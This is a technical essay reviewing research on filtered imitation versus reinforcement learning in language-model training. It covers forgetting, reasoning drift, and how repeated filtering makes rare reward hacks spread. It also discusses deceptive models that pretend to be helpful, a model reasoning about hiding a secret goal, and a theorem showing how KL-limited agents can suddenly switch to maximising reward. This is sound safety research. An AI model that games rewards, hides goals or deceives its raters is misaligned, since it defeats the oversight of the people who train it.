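Suppose a model writes the sorting function 20% of the time, the lookup table 5% of the time, and failing code otherwise. Complete filtering keeps the four-to-one ratio between the two passing answers, so the new model writes the lookup table 20% of the time. Suppose training instead adjusts one score per answer in tiny steps, with fresh answers for each step. When the pass rate reaches 90%, the sorting function is 16 times as common as the lookup table, whose share is only 5.3%. At a pass rate of 99%, the ratio is 51 to one. The more common passing answer gains faster because its gradient is larger. That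 helps here, but training would have favoured the lookup table if it had started out more common.

Imitation that takes one tiny step per fresh batch follows the same path as policy gradient, so the difference between the two methods comes from how far developers train before sampling again. The example is far simpler than a real network, but it fits Dymetman's finding that RL could collapse onto a few valid sequences even when the model could represent the whole filtered distribution.

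The digit task is a cleaner test of staying close to the pretrained network. The researchers calculated "oracle" labels that gave perfect accuracy while changing the network's predictions as little as possible. If the network gave 4 three times the probability of 8, for example, the labels kept that ratio. Imitating these labels preserved more old knowledge than RL did.

The oracle labels have the same distribution as correct answers sampled from the pretrained network, so in this task an almost ideal form of filtered imitation beat RL. But the network had only ten possible outputs, and the researchers could calculate the right proportions exactly. For language models, they instead trained a model on answers from an RL-trained one, and it matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

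### Imitating a language model's own correct answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the case closest to the original safety argument. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and made two training passes over them. They compared this with imitating a 70-billion-parameter model and with GRPO. The models they trained were Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following, general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

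The table shows the results for the smallest Llama model. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks, including two safety tests. KL is again KL(old ‖ new).

| Training | Instructions: loss | KL | MMLU: loss | KL | Countdown: loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| Larger model's correct answers | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
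| GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |

One round of filtered imitation moved the model much further than RL did and damaged its other abilities far more. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but the model then learned less of the new task.

These results seem to contradict the oracle experiment, where imitating the right distribution worked best. The results probably differ because five samples are a poor substitute for a distribution over all possible texts. Repeated training on a few texts can make those texts much more likely than exact filtering would, and can change behaviour on unrelated prompts.

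Chen and colleagues also drew new answers at the start of each epoch. With this change, imitation matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and caused little or no forgetting. Fresh answers are also more varied than repeated ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from freshness alone.

GRPO without the KL penalty had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models trained on instructions. The researchers also tried REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method with no baseline, which comes close to imitating fresh correct answers when rewards are 0 or 1. It forgot about as little as GRPO but often learned less. On Countdown, the eight-billion-parameter Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. Baselines and negative examples can therefore improve performance a great deal with little effect on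 forgetting.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here than in the work of Shenfeld and colleagues. The correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model forgot more after imitating its own answers than after imitating the larger model's, even though the KL divergence was smaller when it imitated its own. Both groups agree that fresh data reduces forgetting, but average KL divergence is not a reliable measure of training's side effects.

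RL can also cause forgetting. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with RL began to lose old behaviour when the new target was far from anything it already did.

### Drift on harder tasks

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that a reward for the final answer sets no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Imitating a fixed dataset does set a finite limit, since a model that drifted without end would predict the data badly, but that limit may be enormous if the dataset contains little ordinary writing. The RL result covers any sequence of models whose reward never falls, so it doesn't show where gradient steps usually lead.

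They then trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using either RL or imitation of annotated solutions. To measure legibility, they had three other models guess each model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. RL produced less legible reasoning at equal accuracy for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

Before RL, Qwen solved about 61% of the problems, counting only its first answer and ignoring the rambling that followed. RL raised this to 79%. Llama rose from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from about 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that RL causes drift when a model has to find new behaviour, but not when it only has to use existing skills more reliably. That would also explain why RL kept models so close to their starting point in the forgetting experiments, if they already had the skills for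 those tasks. However, the imitation runs used clear, ready-made solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how legible a model would stay if it imitated its own filtered answers.

These were small runs with reasoning of at most 256 tokens. The evidence from larger runs is less controlled, but it suggests that a long run can drift a great deal, though not all do. Sullivan and Koller cite illegible reasoning that the evaluation group METR found in GPT-5, and work by Jose (2025) showing that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of such models harms their performance. But in the long GRPO run from the *RLHF Book* lecture, KL divergence levelled off without a penalty.

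*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-following models they came from. Under neutral instructions, average toxicity scores rose from 17.7% to 41.9% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and to 31.4% after GRPO-style training. Stereotyping increased most after GRPO. The comparison averages over different models and datasets, so it can't isolate the effect of the update, but it doesn't support a general rule that imitation preserves safe behaviour better.

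### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model's abilities?

If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it resembles conditioning, and premise 5 is weaker. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL-trained models do better on the first attempt but their base models catch up when k is large. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a problem with no correct samples gives RL no successful reasoning to reinforce. Filtered imitation has the same difficulty.

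RL can reduce the range of problems a model solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, and it loses the rarer approaches that sometimes worked.

Other researchers report gains at large k. Sullivan and Koller cite one 2025 study in which models developed new behaviour during long training on unfamiliar tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend what the model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves small skills, which then combine into reasoning the base model lacked. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as open.

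The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the task about eight times in a trillion attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would detect the ability. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the long task 7.7% of the time, even though the success rate on each step has less than doubled. Either RL or filtered imitation could produce this change.

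## What happens over many rounds of filtering

One round of exact filtering makes an output at most 1/a times as likely as before, where a is the acceptance rate. Developers often run several rounds, each starting from the model that the last one produced, and the limits multiply. After t rounds with acceptance rates a₁, a₂, ..., a_t, an output can be up to 1/(a₁ · a₂ · ... · a_t) times as likely as it was at first. The more the filter keeps rejecting in later rounds, the weaker this limit becomes.

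### When a second round changes nothing

In the median task, a model that has copied the accepted answers exactly writes the sorting function half the time and the lookup table half the time. Both always pass, so the second round accepts every answer and leaves the model unchanged. Further rounds would also change nothing, and the lookup table would stay at four times its original probability.

This holds only if the filter stays the same, always gives an answer the same verdict, and the network copies the accepted answers exactly. Real networks copy imperfectly and can bring back some of what the filter removed. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated filtering for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. A judge accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the judge's own estimate. Over many rounds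 the fitted model converges on that estimate, even though the judge also accepts points some distance from it. The judge's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges on.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose a model draws numbers from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 1, and the filter accepts anything between −1 and 1. The true value is 0.5, and the model's average starts at 1.5. The accepted numbers average 0.39, so refitting the model to them brings it much closer to the truth. But the refitted bell curve still has tails outside the range, mostly above 1. Filtering again removes those tails and lowers the average to 0.11, and further rounds move it towards 0.

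Yi and colleagues found that filtering can still help a great deal. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits became clear with a filter and degenerated without one. The filter gives the model information it lacked but also passes on the judge's mistakes, so the early gains level off or reverse if the judge is biased.

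### Filters that keep raising the standard

A filter that keeps the top 10% of the current model's answers rejects the other 90% in every round. If no two answers tie, six rounds are equivalent to keeping the top millionth of the original model's answers. A hack that gets the highest score and occurs once in a million of the original model's outputs would make up all of the model's outputs after the sixth round.

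Six rounds that each keep one answer in ten need about 60 samples per final answer, while a single filter that strict needs a million. Repeated filtering largely avoids the wasted computation that Jermyn objected to in quantilizers, but it also makes very strong selection practical. This weakens the quantilizer guarantee, which limits expected harm to ten times the original model's after one round and a million times after six.

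Best-of-n compounds in the same way. A sample from a model that imitates best-of-4 is distributed like the best of four original samples, so the best of four such samples is like the best of 16. Ten rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576, which returns the one-in-a-million hack 65% of the time.

The method Marks prefers in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* also keeps selecting for higher scores, because it raises the percentile target as the agent's scores improve. A fixed target, such as a score of at least 80, would act like a pass-or-fail filter and stop selecting once every output met it.

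### Noisy tests

Selection can also continue under a fixed pass-or-fail filter if its verdicts are partly random. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, analyse repeated training in which each sample x has a fixed probability f(x) of being kept. With exact imitation, one round multiplies p(x) by f(x) and rescales, so after t rounds the model's distribution is

p_t(x) = p(x) · f(x)^t / Z_t

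where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. It is also the product of the acceptance rates so far.

In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, hacks always passed, honest solutions passed 90% of the time and failures 5% of the time. Repeating that filter gives these shares:

| Rounds | Hacks | Honest solutions | Failures | Pass rate of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% | 22% |
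| 1 | 0.45% | 81.5% | 18.1% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.68% | 99.3% | 0.07% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 98.6% | under 0.01% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 49% | 51% | under 0.01% | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 99.9% |

Almost all the useful improvement happens in the first three rounds. After that, hardly any failures remain, and the filter mainly favours hacks over honest solutions. This is hard to see in the pass rate, which rises by only a tenth of a percentage point between rounds 3 and 10 while the share of hacks doubles. Stopping once the reward levels off, as Dong and colleagues proposed, would work well here, because honest solutions are most common at round 3.

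If the tests in the example always reject the same tenth of honest solutions, the first round removes those solutions and the rest pass as reliably as the hacks. Hacks keep gaining only if a given honest solution passes on some runs and fails on others, perhaps because of a time limit or an inconsistent judge. In that case, running the tests five times and taking the majority verdict would raise the honest pass rate to 99.1%, and hacks would take about 80 rounds to double relative to honest solutions instead of about seven. Requiring five passes in a row would have the opposite effect, because it would apply five rounds of selection in one.

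A short formula shows when more filtering helps. Let v(x) be anything we care about, such as 1 for an honest solution and 0 otherwise. In one round, its average changes by

Σ p(x) · f(x) · v(x) / a − Σ p(x) · v(x) = Cov(v, f) / a

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with a high v also tend to pass. At the start, honest solutions pass far more often than the average answer, so the covariance is positive. Once the failures have gone, the only other answers are hacks, which pass more often than honest solutions, and the covariance turns negative. A filter that works well on the first model's outputs can therefore be harmful on a later model's outputs without any change to the filter.

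*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for models that learn from users' choices when some users are malicious. The average true reward keeps rising if the malicious users' preferences are positively correlated with those of genuine users. If the correlation is negative, the reward may fluctuate or fall short of the maximum. This correlation also depends on the current model's outputs, so checking it only for the first model is not enough.

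All these calculations assume unlimited samples. Yang and colleagues show that if every round uses the same number of accepted answers, random error leaves at least a one-in-four chance that the model falls short of the best possible reward, however many rounds it trains for. If the number grows each round, the model can get arbitrarily close to the best reward. Growing datasets also did better in their experiments on image denoising and mathematics problems. Limited sampling can delay a rare hack, since 100,000 samples have less than a 10% chance of containing one that occurs once in a million. Larger datasets in later rounds make such a hack more likely to appear.

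### Why repeated choice maximises reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) developed the main theory of repeated selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image services such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The enlarged pictures can end up in later models' training data.

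In their account, the current model produces K outputs, and a person picks output y_k with probability

exp(r(y_k)) / Σ exp(r(y_j))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all K outputs. With two outputs whose rewards are 2 and 0, the person picks the better one 88% of the time. The next model imitates the picks exactly. As with any rule that picks one of K samples, one round can make an output at most K times as likely.

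Repeating this process drives the average reward to its maximum. To see why, let w = exp(r) and compare the picked output with a random one from the same K. On average, the picked output's w is higher by

Σ_{i<j} (w_i − w_j)² / (K · Σ w_i)

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if all K outputs are equally good. The sum in the denominator is at most K · w_max, where w_max is the highest possible value, and the expected squared difference between two independent samples is twice the variance. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so

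E_{t+1}[w] ≥ E_t[w] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[w] / w_max

The average rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance. Because the average can never exceed w_max, the gains have a finite sum. The variances must then also have a finite sum, so the variance shrinks to zero.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model can't settle on a mediocre reward. They show that outputs with near-maximal reward never become less common from one round to the next. As long as the average reward is clearly below the maximum, these outputs keep the variance of the reward above some fixed level, so the average keeps rising. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the first model gives some probability to outputs near that limit.

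When K is very large, each round simply multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the model is

p_t(y) = p_0(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z

The ideal result of KL-regularised RL has exp(r(y)/β) in the same place, so t rounds are equivalent to RL with β = 1/t. For example, fifty rounds match a penalty weight of 0.02. The noisy filter fits the same formula if the reward is ln f. In the ideal case, adding rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, which removes much of the contrast that premise 5 draws between filtered imitation and RL.

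A small K slows the process. In Marks's example, exponential weighting raised the share of games that exploit a bug from one in 10,000 to 91% in a single step. If a person instead chooses among four games at a time, that share is at most 0.04% after the first round, but it reaches about a third after six rounds and about 80% after seven.

Over many rounds, the process converges to the first model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, provided that the first model gave those outputs some probability. Their probabilities relative to one another stay the same, and no new outputs appear. As with a single round, though, restricting the model to outputs it could already produce excludes very little, and if only a hack gets the highest reward, the process converges to a model that always hacks.

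Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they drew 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce mostly aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

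### Mixing in original data

Marks's suggestion of keeping a fixed share of human records in the training data also works with samples from the first model. Let α be the share of original data in every round, and let M be the largest factor by which any output has become more likely so far. Choosing among K samples can multiply that factor by K, but only in the new part of the data. In the next round, the factor is therefore at most

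α + (1 − α) · K · M

If (1 − α) · K is less than 1, M can never exceed

α / (1 − (1 − α) · K)

no matter how many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues prove this limit on every output and use it to bound the KL divergence from the original distribution, which is at most the logarithm of the same number.

The condition is equivalent to α > 1 − 1/K. Developers who choose between two samples need more than 50% of their data to be original, and those who choose among ten need more than 90%. With two samples and 60% original data, no output ever becomes more than three times as likely. With 51% original data, the limit is about 25 times, and with 50% the theorem gives no limit.

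What can happen without that guarantee? Suppose half the data is always original, the original model hacks once in a million outputs, and a hack wins whenever it is among the K samples. If m is the current share of hacks, at least one of K samples is a hack with probability 1 − (1 − m)^K. Writing ε for the original rate of one in a million, the share settles where

m = ½ε + ½(1 − (1 − m)^K)

For K = 2, the right-hand side is ½ε + m − ½m², so m² = ε and m is 0.1%. For K = 4, ε hardly matters. If we leave it out and write s for 1 − m, the equation becomes s⁴ − 2s + 1 = 0. Dividing by s − 1 leaves s³ + s² + s = 1, so s is about 0.544 and the model hacks about 46% of the time. This illustration assumes exact imitation and a hack that always wins, and it is not a forecast for a real model. But it shows that a half share of original data can protect well under mild selection and very little under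 slightly stronger selection.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) finds the same threshold when raters disagree with one another. Above it, the model converges to a single distribution, and small changes in the reward have only small effects. Without original data, the process still converges, but a tiny change in the reward can alter where it ends up. For example, two answers that start out equally common and have equal rewards stay equally common. If one answer's reward is 0.01 higher, that answer is 148 times as common as the other after 500 rounds with many candidates per round.

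Original data limits how much filtering can increase correct answers, just as it limits hacks. If a model fails 80% of the time and half its training data in every round is original, it will still fail at least 40% of the time. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up higher than at the start. In their image experiment with two-thirds real data, the reward rose and then levelled off while the classes stayed roughly balanced. But if the original model rarely solves a task, including enough original data to give a useful guarantee also rules out a high success rate.

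Marks's agent avoids part of this drawback because it learns from all its data and aims for a high score only when it acts. But the score target brings back the same threshold. If the agent aims for the top tenth of its mixed data, a rare top-scoring hack becomes ten times as common in its games as in the data. If half the data is original, the hack still becomes five times as common each round, and developers would need more than 90% original data to stop it from spreading. Original data also can't repair a bad filter, and Wei and Zhang conclude that adding it is not a sufficient defence against malicious selection.

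Another approach is to vary the filter. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies training that switches at random between two rewards. If each reward favours a separate group of outputs and gives low scores to the other group, the model keeps both groups without needing any original data, roughly in proportion to how often developers use each reward. This result concerns the variety of outputs, and if the highest-scoring outputs under each reward are hacks, the model learns both kinds of hack.

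However, switching can help when honest solutions usually pass both filters. Suppose honest solutions pass each filter 90% of the time, while a certain hack always passes the first but passes the second only 5% of the time. If half the training data comes from each filter and most answers are honest, the hack's share falls by about 40% per round. Under the first filter alone, it would rise by about 11% per round.

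### Does selection displace pretraining?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more general argument about long training loops. He says AI systems can become very capable either by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless, or by searching for actions that bring about some outcome, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation and that this explains why they behave fairly well.

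In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years. When people open the box, they find new fields of science built on other new fields, comparable to everything humanity has invented since 30,000 BC. He doubted that the language models of the time could do this. He argues that any system that could would have to keep updating its weights with its own discoveries, and would need some way to select which ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seems right would let errors pile up, so the selection would have to depend on what works. Over the centuries, pretraining would influence the system less and less, and the selection criterion would influence it more and more.

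The formula for repeated noisy filtering contains a simple version of this argument. For any two outputs x and y,

ln(p_t(x)/p_t(y)) = ln(p(x)/p(y)) + t · ln(f(x)/f(y))

The first term on the right comes from the pretrained model and stays fixed, while the second comes from the filter and grows with every round. In the example with three kinds of answer, honest solutions start out 200 times as likely as hacks, a log ratio of 5.3 nats. Each round of filtering shifts that ratio by 0.105 nats towards hacks, so the two become equally likely after about 50 rounds.

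If two outputs do equally well under the filter, the formula's second term is zero, so the pretrained model's preference between them is never diluted. A decent character could therefore survive any number of rounds if decent and ruthless behaviour scored the same. Byrnes expects decent behaviour to tie at best, because a ruthless system can copy any decent behaviour that scores well and drop it when it no longer does. Another participant replied that keeping up a pretence takes effort and risks punishment, so a system that simply follows the rules might score higher. Which one scores higher depends largely on how often cheating would help and how reliably the overseers would notice.

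One commenter under the essay was moderately optimistic, suggesting that developers could mix in character training throughout so that the selection criterion never accounts for all of the training. The model might also judge new ideas by its existing values, much as people do. Byrnes replied that current character training works because the model has learned from human text that people who promise honesty usually go on to be honest. As the weights drift from pretraining, there is less reason to expect this to work. Using a fixed copy of an earlier model as the judge would avoid that problem, but the newer model might learn to fool it.

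The calculation for original data supports part of each position. A fixed share of character training keeps some influence forever, so dilution is not inevitable. But stronger selection requires a larger share, and if the share is too small, a rare behaviour can still spread widely. Byrnes's case is also harder than the one in the theorem, because nobody has original data about a science that doesn't exist yet.

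His argument gives little reason to prefer filtered imitation to RL. A loop that filters samples by their results and imitates the ones that pass also selects on outcomes, and with enough rounds the selection criterion would determine what the model does. Whether the resulting behavior is ruthless depends on what the criterion rewards, which the dilution argument doesn't settle.

### Slow drift as a chance to intervene

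Marks hoped that if repeated imitation went wrong, it would at least do so slowly. If an agent discovers a deceptive strategy with a very high reward, the strategy will still look unusual among its training records, and Marks thought it might take many more rounds to look normal. That would leave time for the human feedback he proposed. He also thought developers might find it easy to adjust how fast the behaviour shifts.

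The table shows how quickly a one-in-a-million hack spreads if it always gets the highest score and the model imitates exactly.

| Rounds | Keeping the top 10% | Best-of-4 | Best-of-4 with half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.001% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 0.15% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Suppose people read 1,000 outputs after every round and recognise the hack when they see it. Under best-of-4, they have a 98% chance of finding it in round 6, four rounds before it makes up most of the outputs. If developers keep the top 10% instead, readers will almost certainly find it in round 4, when its share is 1%, two rounds before it makes up most of the outputs. Under best-of-1,000, its share rises from 0.1% after the first round to 63% after the second, so people who miss it in the first round may not find it before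 it makes up most of the outputs. Using half original data in each round roughly doubles the time available under best-of-4, but doesn't stop the hack from eventually spreading.

This supports Marks's hope for mild selection and frequent inspection. That hope also depends on people recognising the hack, and they might not if it looks like ordinary code or is designed to deceive them.

Reinforcement learning can start slowly too. A policy-gradient run that adjusts one score per answer changes rare answers very little at first, because the size of the change depends on how often the model writes them. Despite both calculations, a real network may not start gradually, because training on a few lookup tables can make them more common even on prompts for which the model has never written one.

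## Whether staying close to the pretrained model makes a model less goal-directed

One round of exact filtering limits how much more likely any output can become. That limit supports the safety argument's claim about goals only if the pretrained model's ordinary behaviour is acceptably safe (premise 1) and a model close to it is less goal-directed than one far from it (premise 4). Both premises depend on what a network learns by predicting text, much of which people wrote while pursuing goals.

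### Goals in the pretrained model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network can't predict a story well without modelling what the characters want and what they will do to get it. They call these characters personas. Their example is a story completed by the pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job himself. In their view, training a network to act as an assistant mostly refines one persona, whose goals then guide the assistant's behaviour.

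A network might write about David's goals without having any itself, but that distinction matters less once its output has effects. Byrnes gives the example of a pretrained model continuing "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. If the model can operate tools, the same prediction becomes a purposeful action.

Some goals a network can borrow from text are bad. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model said the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and reasoned about how to keep it hidden. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal, so it probably came from the pretraining text. Because the prompt suggested a hidden goal, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it is evidence against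 a version of premise 1 that covers everything in the prior.

Filtering for success can also make goal pursuit more common. Suppose that on a hard programming task, 90% of a pretrained model's samples imitate casual forum users, who succeed 10% of the time, and 10% imitate persistent experts, who succeed 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, 90 casual attempts and 80 expert ones pass, so filtering raises the experts' share from 10% to 47%. A model that copied the accepted samples exactly would imitate experts that often, yet its KL divergence from the pretrained model would be only 1.77 nats. Developers usually want that persistence, but the example shows that a model can become much more goal-directed while staying close to the pretrained one.

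### Why one round can leave an over-cautious agent

Premise 4 has some support from work on how imitators plan. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a game where a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. A player who chooses a heart first wins half the time, whatever they choose next. All other sequences lose.

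Suppose we now train a model only on the winning games of players who choose at random. Two thirds of these games open with a heart, because most players who open with a diamond spoil it with a later heart. The model therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would follow a first diamond with two more. It chooses its first move as if the original players would make the later ones, but it would play those much better itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It makes a model avoid plans that need several good moves in a row.

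Further rounds remove the mismatch, because the new winning games come from a model that finishes what it starts. With exact imitation, the figures are:

| Rounds of filtering | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this happens in general for tasks that have finitely many situations, actions and steps and end in a win or a loss. If the initial model gives every action some probability, repeatedly keeping the successful attempts and imitating them leads to an optimal policy. The caution that supports premise 4 therefore lasts only through the early rounds.

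They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and prompted it to win against an opponent who moved at random. When it went first, it scored 0.71, with a draw counting as half a win. After two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games, it scored 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell and then rose. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only describes the limit.

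Imitators have a related weakness when the people they copy knew something that isn't in the records. A model that guesses a research paper's author may then rely on its guess as evidence, because the people it imitates usually know the name they write down. Training the model on the results of its own actions corrects this too. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes keep both weaknesses deliberately, to limit what a powerful model can do. They would then give up some of the performance that repeated filtering is supposed to provide.

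### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

Even if every answer the filter accepts is helpful, developers still don't know what the model has learned to imitate. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of the *Conditioning Predictive Models* sequence, that training for helpfulness could select for a model that imitates "a very helpful AI" or one that imitates "an AI pretending to be helpful". Both would score well during training, but the pretender would behave differently when it saw an opportunity to do something else.

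Other rewards have the same problem. If people reward pictures for beauty, a model might learn to predict pictures from a more beautiful world, pictures that suit those particular raters' tastes, or pictures by an artist desperate for their approval. Rewarding pictures for containing a cat is much less ambiguous, because a cat is either there or not.

If the helpful AI and the pretender write the same answers in training, they pass equally often, so filtered imitation doesn't change the odds between them. In the ideal case, KL-regularised RL doesn't change them either, because, as Korbak and colleagues showed, it reweights the same prior by the reward. If the pretender studies its raters and always passes, while the helpful AI passes 95% of the time, each round shifts the odds slightly towards the pretender. If they start at 99 to one against it, they would be even after about 90 rounds.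 Jermyn worries that heavy sampling might find a deceptive agent, which would be the same process happening faster.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider fine-tuning on high-reward samples essentially the same as applying the RL update directly. They think supervised training seems fairly safe when it continues pretraining with similar data, but a model's own selected outputs are not a representative record of the world. Training on these outputs could also teach the model to predict AI systems instead of people. The researchers see one advantage in asking a decision transformer for a particular score, although a careless developer could ask for a score far beyond any in the data.

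The persona account gives another reason to care about which samples pass the filter. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a prompt, because training on that answer should make the assistant more like that character. In experiments they cite, models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned. By this reasoning, training on a lookup table that passed the filter would make the assistant more like a character who cheats, whether developers use imitation or reinforcement learning.

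One test suggests that training changes more than the answers developers select. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with the result that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In a set of 50 such prompts, the pretrained network usually gave both results about equal probability. A neutral predictor of text would do the same, so the assistant's preferences had spread to its predictions of the user's words. The comparison covers Claude's whole post-training and can't separate the effect of imitation from that of RL.

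### A rare first step

An early choice in an output can also determine everything that follows. Suppose an agent repairs software in attempts of 1,000 tokens. It nearly always begins by reading the bug report, but once in 500 attempts it begins by looking for the test file. After that, the pretrained model predicts text typical of an author who cheats, and the attempt always ends in a reward hack.

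A model that always chose the rare opening and otherwise followed the pretrained model's predictions would hack every time. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model would be ln 500, or 6.2 nats, all from the first choice. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, which looks negligible.

One round of filtering can't change the model that much. If hacks always pass and honest attempts pass at random half the time, it raises the share of hacks from 0.2% to 0.4%. But each further round doubles the odds of a hack, and after nine rounds just over half of the attempts are hacks.

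### The theorem on Bayesian imitators

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar switch is available to any sufficiently capable agent whose only restraint is a KL limit. In the paper's setting, trusted people choose an agent's first actions, and a Bayesian imitator learns from these to predict what the people would do next. An RL agent then takes over and maximises a reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator under a limit.

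The imitator is an idealised one called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that might be producing the people's actions a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. Every computable explanation therefore starts with some weight, and simpler ones start with more. The imitator then rules out or downgrades programs that predict the actions badly.

Suppose an event happens for the first time. Any program that has predicted the people well can be given an extra rule, which predicts that once this event has happened, they will do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. The rule makes the program Δ bits longer, so the new program's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two programs made identical predictions before the event, so past data cannot change their relative weight. The imitator must therefore give a probability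 of at least 2^(−Δ) to the people suddenly starting to maximise reward.

An agent that does this has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats. The agent incurs this divergence only once, so the total does not grow however long it acts. Δ is the combined length of the shortest programs for computing the reward, recognising the event, and specifying the reward level to aim for, plus a constant for the code that searches for a policy. If Δ were only 20 bits, far fewer than a real program of this kind would need, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the agent would need a KL budget of 13.9 nats.

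More training data does little to solve the problem. The number of observed actions doesn't appear in the bound, and more data only makes the events that haven't happened yet take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. The agent can also behave normally while it waits for such an event, which saves its budget for later.

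The underlying problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, which mainly ensures that the imitator assigns enough probability to what people do. The agent's limit applies to KL(agent ‖ imitator). Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to pressing it. An agent that presses the button once in 1,000 times, and otherwise matches the imitator, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

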